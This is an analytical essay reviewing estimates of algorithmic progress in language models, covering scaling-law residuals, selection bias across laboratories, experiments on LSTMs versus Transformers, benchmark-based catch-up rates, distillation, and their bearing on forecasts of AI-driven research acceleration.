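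As a simpler check, they also took models with about the same score and fitted a line to their training compute over time. In the conference version, the compute needed to reach two target scores halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year. Both are slower than the headline rate, though each line is fitted to only a handful of models.

### Better laboratories may also choose different amounts of compute

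The augmented scaling law assumes that the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date, so models released on the same day by a leading company and a university are treated as having equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. Differences between laboratories would mostly add noise if they were random, but they probably aren't, because developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use.

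If laboratories with better methods also use more data, software progress will look slower than it was. Suppose two models come out in the same year, and one has ten times more training text and methods that make each token twice as valuable. Its effective data is 20 times larger, but an analyst who assumes equal methods will attribute the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in text. The estimated return to data will then be 30% too high, because log₁₀ 20 is 1.3. Since datasets have grown over the years, the analyst will also attribute too much of the long-run improvement to that growth and too little to software. If better laboratories use less data, progress will look too fast.

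Whitfill finds both cases plausible. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company whose methods are good enough to beat its rivals using a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a bigger one.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results for models with the same dates and dataset sizes as those in the original study. In the simulation, the true growth rate of data efficiency was 45% a year, compounded continuously as in the formula, which gives a yearly multiple of e^0.45, or 1.57.

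| Correlation between dataset size and quality of methods | Estimated growth rate | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.18 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5 |

These results depend on how much the laboratories' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume. He cautions against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

Experiments suggest that the original estimate may be too high. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same methods, differences in laboratory quality can't distort the result, and the exponent for data is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The growth rate of data efficiency is β_year divided by β_data, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce the rate from 0.9 to 0.1, and the yearly multiple from 2.5 to 1.1.

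Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the main reason may be the range of models they studied. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4×10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, Ho and colleagues' curve and the experimental one have similar slopes.

The formulas also differ. The experimental exponent describes how fast the loss approaches its floor *E*, while the exponent of 0.04 describes how fast the entire loss falls towards zero. The second exponent is smaller even for the same models. Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor and got nearly the same exponents, but that fit put the floor close to zero, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. The ninefold figure therefore probably overstates the bias, but the objection is still valid.

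### An estimate from the length of tasks

Measuring the return to compute separately avoids part of this problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of several sizes trained with largely the same methods. It measures performance by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Within these families, ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.454.

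They then calculated software progress explicitly as a residual. In logarithmic form,

growth of software = (growth of time horizon ÷ return to compute) − growth of training compute.

METR reported that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives a logarithmic growth rate of 2.62 for effective compute, or about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows 3.9-fold a year, software accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

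Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is also threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37 times. Its agreement with the older figure is weak evidence because the intervals are so wide. The new estimate has the advantage that it includes some gains from post-training and is based on performance on practical tasks. However, the return to compute was estimated from only two model families, Qwen and Llama. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

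There were also signs that the return falls as models get larger. If so, a return measured on these families may be too high for frontier models, which would make the estimate of software progress too low.

### Ho's reply

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts Whitfill's objection. He calls the assumption that all laboratories have equally good software "clearly false" and says the possible ninefold error is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He no longer thinks anyone should confidently quote 3 times a year or any other exact number, but he still finds "several times per year" plausible. His best guess is tenfold once post-training is included.

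Part of his case is that different methods all give fast rates. But most of them rely on records of past models, and Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all such estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer one scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. He converts the difference in scores into a multiple using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores across OpenAI's earlier models. Those models also benefited from better methods over time, so he may be overestimating the return to compute and underestimating software progress. But by 2025 developers had known the test for years, and any training aimed at it would make progress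 look faster than it was.

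## Laboratory tests of where the gain comes from: LSTMs and Transformers

The statistical estimate, a 22,000-fold gain in roughly a decade, doesn't show which improvements were responsible. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small models with and without well-known improvements from 2012 to 2023 and measured how much compute each one saved. Even after adding other researchers' results, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in models of that size. They argue that most of the rest comes from two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger.

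The move from LSTMs to Transformers is the more important of the two. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were the usual design for language models until about 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries information about earlier tokens forward in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer connects each token directly to the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once during training.

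Gundlach and colleagues revised many of their figures in November 2026, a year after the first version. The revision roughly halved their estimate of the total gain, from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold.

### Removing one improvement at a time

They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. They swapped one modern component for its predecessor, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens, which is very poor by current standards.

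| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for updating parameters, instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

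Other researchers' estimates for rotary encoding range from 10% to 70%, so individual entries are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

The separate gains don't multiply to give the combined gain. To approximate the Transformer of 2017, the researchers reversed four of the changes at once. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but they measured a 1.33-fold difference. For the whole distance from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. An old component may do badly mainly because it doesn't fit the newer ones around it, in which case reversing changes one at a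 time exaggerates the value of each.

The size of the shortfall depends on the calculation. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the full gain over the LSTM, however, individual runs give 5.9, which is even further below 21.7. With either method, multiplying published gains together will probably overstate progress.

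Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these factors by the measured 7.9 gives a 76-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

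### An advantage that grows with compute

The researchers then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each design, they fitted a curve in which the loss above a floor of 1.9 falls as a power of training compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so extra compute reduces the loss faster for Transformers.

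The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows as the target gets harder, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower loss. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the smaller improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

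This is why Gundlach and colleagues treat the efficiency gain as a function *f*(*C*). A model trained with the old method and compute *C* performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute *C*/*f*(*C*). For most of the components they tested, *f* is roughly constant, but for the move from LSTMs to Transformers it keeps rising as compute grows.

The gain also rises with compute for the other important change, a corrected balance between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as *C*^0.73 and training tokens only as *C*^0.27. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change instead of testing it by experiment. They took the Chinchilla law as correct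 and worked out how much compute the older rule would waste. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 times at 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴.

Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

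Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes produced 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that the researchers attribute to a decade of Moore's law.

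A gain of 3,360 over eleven years is 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the statistical estimate. Gundlach and colleagues divide 22,000 by 3,360 and conclude that a factor of 6.5 is unexplained. But the 22,000 figure, from Ho and colleagues, covers only 2014 to 2023. At 2.8 times a year, eleven years of progress would be about 90,000-fold, which makes the unexplained factor more than 25. Better data and the many smaller improvements that nobody has tested could account for some of it. Byrnes was puzzled that the first version seemed to explain all the measured progress while leaving out, for example, the methods that let models handle long passages. The revised total leaves more progress that such methods could explain.

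### Measured progress with no new ideas

Suppose *f*(*C*) grows as *C*^0.2, where *C* is the compute that the old method would need, and *C* grows fivefold every year. The measured gain then rises by a factor of 5^0.2, or 1.38, each year. After five years it is five times larger, although nobody has improved the method. If the compute used with the new method grows fivefold every year instead, the old method's requirement grows even faster, and the measured gain rises by a factor of 1.5 each year.

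Byrnes gives an example in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger. By 2025, the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs has grown tenfold. Ho and colleagues' formula uses the same exponents for every year, so it can't represent a curve that became steeper, and an analyst using it would record this as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

The measured rate therefore depends on the model that researchers choose as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get larger every year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers of the same period stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. To find out whether developers have found better methods since last year, researchers have to compare this year's method with last year's at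 the same scale, because a comparison with an LSTM can keep showing rapid growth long after improvement has stopped.

The rate of zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that contradict this. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ, but if either is right, Gundlach and colleagues have counted a third scale-dependent improvement as a fixed one.

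### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to the models of 2023 means extending the curves across five orders of magnitude. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the effect might change with scale. Two curves that diverge for small models could run parallel for large ones, and nobody has tested this experimentally.

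Even 1.3×10²² FLOP is far below the real frontier. Ho explains that Gundlach and colleagues define the frontier by a trend through Epoch AI's list of notable models, most of which are smaller than the leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly 40,000 times more compute than 1.3×10²² FLOP, so applying the 352-fold figure to current models would require an even longer extrapolation.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes by varying the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction. They kept the curve fixed to the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years, so the yearly rate is much less sensitive than the total. Without that fixed point, the total ranged from 17 to over two million times, but most of those curves no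 longer matched the models the researchers trained. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, which specialists long considered much worse than newer rules for training Transformers until others found that it does well with very small batches. Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, but they have some answers:

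- The exponent for their modern Transformer agrees with another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106.
- LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size they tried.
- Moving the loss floor anywhere between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the results fairly little.

Earlier research on the slopes is mixed. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that among models of sound, Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. A year later, Bansal and colleagues compared several designs for machine translation, including a hybrid of the two, and found little difference in how fast they improved with more data. The new experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale among small language models. The evidence for the 352-fold figure is much weaker, because the figure depends on that growth continuing at the same rate.

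### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training text, because a model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Their factor of 3 for better data comes from a large comparison of datasets, in which most of the older web datasets differed from one another by at most a factor of 3. The team that made the comparison reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

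Ho thinks better data explains most recent progress. His best guess of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Scale-dependent methods also can't easily explain why models improved in a year when training compute hardly grew. But Ho isn't sure better data is enough either, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still find very fast progress.

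Gains from data may also change with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from rewards, and very small models rarely do. Forethought considers this likely but knows of no conclusive evidence.

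Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. Their history ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared, and counts only savings in training FLOP. Some of the improvements they tested, such as the newer learning-rate schedules, save little compute but make training more reliable, which matters a lot to a company about to start an expensive run.

### Forecasts that hold compute fixed

Scale-dependent gains matter most for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems improved AI software without additional chips. These forecasts usually rely on rates of software progress measured over periods when training compute was growing quickly.

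Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain the problem with a simple formula. Analysts commonly assume that

capability = *A* × *T*,

where *T* is training compute and *A*, the efficiency of the software, is the residual. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues call this model misspecified, meaning that its formula has the wrong form, and offer an extreme alternative:

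capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Here better software helps only if there is enough compute to use it. Suppose *A* is 50 and *T* is 10. Capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Doubling *A* to 100 leaves capability at 100, but doubling *T* to 20 raises it to 400. An analyst who assumes the first formula divides capability by *T*, gets 10 before the change in *T* and 20 after it, and wrongly concludes that the software became twice as good, when only the compute changed.

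Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That is fair for small models but too strong for frontier ones, where the evidence is an extrapolation. The same paper also explains why the finding may not be a good guide to a future with fixed compute. Researchers may have developed methods that work best in large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

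The main calculation in the same paper still uses the first formula and a threefold yearly gain, with a note that it sets scale dependence aside. In this calculation, AI progress would start to accelerate by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. A rough estimate of the increase per point since early 2025 is 9%.

Forethought's figures suggest how much scale dependence could change that threshold. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought puts the gain at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, and at 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is half the first. Forethought spreads the progress over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Ho starts from 2012 with nearly the same total gain and gets a slower rate of 2.23 times a year,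 or a doubling about every ten months. The starting date changes both of Forethought's doubling times but not their ratio. If only half of the logarithmic gain is available at fixed compute, Cunningham and colleagues' formula puts the threshold at about 31% instead of 15%.

The finding could also mean that rapid progress at fixed compute is more likely. Forethought argues that larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales, in which case past rates could overstate or understate future progress. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from a single invention, the Transformer, and we can't tell from the record when another like it will appear.

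Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall requires larger training runs, the limit would remain effective for longer than the threefold rate suggests. But a policy that allowed training runs to grow while trying to hold back better methods would be harder to enforce, because with enough compute even a badly built Transformer beats an LSTM by so much that researchers would almost certainly notice.

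Tadepalli's simulation shows how much can depend on how these estimates are treated. It calculates the rate of efficiency progress as a weighted average of four logarithmic growth rates.

| What the figure measures | Growth rate | Yearly multiple | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train a language model | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
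| Compute needed to train an image classifier | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

Tadepalli wants to know how much research a fixed stock of chips could do, so the compute needed to run models gets the most weight, but none of the four figures measures this exactly. The lowest figure is the most questionable because it spreads a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years and leaves out the Transformer, although Transformers are several times more efficient than LSTMs even in tiny training runs. It therefore understates progress at fixed compute, while the figure of 0.99 probably overstates it because compute was growing throughout the period it covers. The lowest figure is also meant to measure only one part of the progress that the 0.99 figure measures as a whole, so averaging the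 two does not give an estimate of either.

The choice affects the result. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate by itself only if efficiency grows faster than research effort, which grows at a rate of 0.86. The weighted average for efficiency growth, 0.92, is 1.07 times that rate, barely above the threshold. Without the lowest estimate, 0.09, and with its weight divided equally between the other two training estimates, the ratio would be 1.24. The simulation's 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes 0.09, although that estimate helped determine the range's centre, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source and ignores the disagreement between sources. Yet the efficiency growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all the other inputs together.

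## Six to sixty times a year: estimates from benchmark scores

Most of the evidence so far comes from models released before 2024. Three newer studies cover language models from late 2022 to late 2025 and compare their benchmark scores instead of their errors in predicting text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, so these studies capture some gains that the threefold estimate left out. Two of them estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 6 to 60 each year. The third separates progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular developers, which helps explain why the other two estimates are so high.

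### Lines through the cheapest models

Scher got the catch-up rate of 60 by combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scher fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index, using only the models that set a new low in compute for that score.

| Score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
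|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | 26 times |
| 40 | 6 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | 2 times |
| 55 | 2 | 11 times |
| 60 | 2 | 6 times |

Scher averaged the slopes using subjective weights, giving zero weight to lines with only two models. The result is 57 times a year, rounded to 60. The median of the twelve slopes is 16. Much of the difference comes from the line at 45 points, and without it the weighted average would be about 25.

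Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The 60 in the title is the upper end of Barnett's range and three times Scher's guess.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with an eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of at least 46 a year. But the newer model reasons step by step before answering, and it produced about seven times as much text on the same tests. Generating the extra text takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving in training.

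### Five to the power of twelve

A trend line fitted to a few models can be badly wrong if they were released close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. It is more likely that xAI used more compute than that score required than that a month of extraordinary discoveries produced the saving. Spread over two years, the same fivefold difference would be only 2.2 times a year.

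Scher's line at 45 points, which covers less than seven months, has this problem. It starts with Grok 3 in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. But wasteful models don't explain the overall result, because when Scher removed both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

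A more general problem is that the leading companies rarely publish the compute behind their models, so outsiders have to estimate it, and many important models have no estimate at all. In Scher's data, GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo lack either a compute estimate or a score. The line at 5 points therefore starts from far more compute than that score required, which makes the later fall in compute look too steep. The data also leave out OpenAI's o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute.

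Errors in the estimates don't cancel out either, because the method keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute. A model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200 times a year because the figures for a couple of models were wrong.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

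A benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models all score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method that testing organisations developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

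expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a low α, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a higher α.

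Ho, Denain and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values of *C*, *D* and α that came closest to reproducing them all. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the researchers didn't assume a rising trend in the results.

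The current index also estimates the uncertainty in each model's capability score, and it includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. But it still reduces each model to one number. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Claude led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone.

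### Six, ten or twenty

To turn capabilities into an efficiency gain, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the software. Like Whitfill and colleagues, they estimated *k* from families of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

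The answer depends heavily on which family supplies *k*:

| Family | Return to compute (*k*) | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

A lower *k* means that software accounts for more of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the result for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried tracking the models with the best software instead of the most capable models, which raised the central estimate from 6× to 9× per year.

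Their second method is close to Scher's. They fitted lines to the cheapest models in ten narrow bands of capability and got yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. They reasonably consider this less reliable than their main estimate, but Scher is also right to reply that the main estimate relies on only 12 models for *k*, which is hardly a larger sample.

The third method regressed capability on compute and release date together and gave an estimate of 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. Like the threefold estimate, it can't reliably separate compute from software. Another variant estimated *k* from all the models at once, ignoring their dates. This attributes some software gains to compute, and the estimated rate for the most capable models dropped to 2.7 times a year. The headline estimate of 6 is a reasonable middle value, but these data can't rule out 3 or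 20.

### Shared progress and developers' own methods

Averages like these treat all developers as equally efficient, which was Whitfill's objection to the threefold estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated developers' differences directly, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for random guessing. Their regression is

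ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is the score as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and about 1 at 73%. Ten times more compute adds 0.79. The period term captures progress that developers shared, the developer term captures each one's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers everything particular to one model.

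The period term is 0.69 higher for models from July 2024 to March 2025 than for models from October 2022 to September 2023. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score about 7.5-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the reduction was about 3.5-fold per year.

That is close to the older threefold estimate but far from precise. The regression's term for the middle period is slightly higher than its term for the last, so all the measured shared progress happened in the first half of the sample. When Mertens and colleagues included only ten major developers, the shared gain was 2.2-fold over the whole period and not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The rate also leaves out any improvement that one developer made and others didn't copy.

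Differences between developers were much larger than the shared gain. The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, needed about 61 times less compute than a typical small developer to reach the same score. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th.

### Why catching up is faster

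The regression explains progress at the frontier very differently from progress below it. The best model in the first period of the data, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself would have added 2.9, and shared progress added only 0.7. GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models, which lowered its score. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance.

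For a modest score of 15%, the comparison is between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B, which scored slightly higher with 50 times less compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally to this fall in compute. Including small developers increases the fall to nearly 8,000-fold. Even spread over the full 30 months of the sample, these falls are about 5-fold and 36-fold a year.

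One model among hundreds can set the record for the least compute needed to reach a given score. The record can therefore fall as more developers try, even if methods never improve. In these data, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, the best of 30 models will typically be about 19 times more efficient than the average one. An early record may be the best result from only one or two models, while a later one may be the best from dozens.

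Smaller developers also have more reason to save compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company at the frontier has to find methods that work at a scale nobody has tried, and it can raise its score further by spending more. Smaller developers can instead choose a target that others have already reached and look for the way to reach it with the least compute.

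This explains why catch-up rates are higher, but the 80–90% figure probably overstates the role of compute at the frontier. Llama 2 70B wasn't the leading model of its time, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it rose about 14-fold between the two periods, not 5,000-fold. By the regression's coefficient, a 14-fold increase adds 0.9 to the log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

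The compute figures are also doubtful. The GPT-4.5 figure of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for undisclosed models. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without that website's figures and still found that compute contributed the most. In that analysis, the top model was DeepSeek-V3, to which they assign about 6×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is 3.8×10²⁴, about 17 times lower. The higher figure appears to be based on all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although the model uses only about one in 18 of them for each token.

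The sample ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, so it can't show whether the balance between compute and software has changed since then.

### The teacher's compute

Distillation also lowers the compute needed to catch up, but as with DistilBERT, the usual count overstates the saving. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by removing parts of a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. Its compute figure therefore leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities.

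Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason. When they put those models back, the central rate was about 5 times a year instead of 6, so distillation doesn't obviously explain their result. But they couldn't identify distilled models reliably, because companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. They think even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it came out, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

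Scher sees no good reason to exclude distilled models from a catch-up rate, since followers will usually have stronger models to learn from. A rate that includes them is suitable for forecasting when followers will match an existing model, but not for Barnett's scenario, in which a ban would cut off the supply of new models to learn from.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven across skills, with the largest gains where a developer lacks a full training process of its own. Most distillation, in this account, uses a strong model to clean and refine existing text, which takes a lot of compute to produce a small amount of good training data. The compute figure for the final training run also excludes this work.

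The estimates also leave out the compute used for experiments. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more. Developers behind the frontier should in theory need fewer experiments, leaving more of their compute for final runs. Epoch AI found some sign of this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), so the evidence is inconclusive.

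### Better data or better preparation for the test

Some of the measured gain may come from training models for the benchmarks themselves. To check, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test is weak because it used only 19 benchmarks and because practice on one kind of question can raise scores on similar tests that no company reports. A gap of 0.12 units also isn't trivial, since by the paper's main conversion it is equivalent to roughly doubling the training compute.

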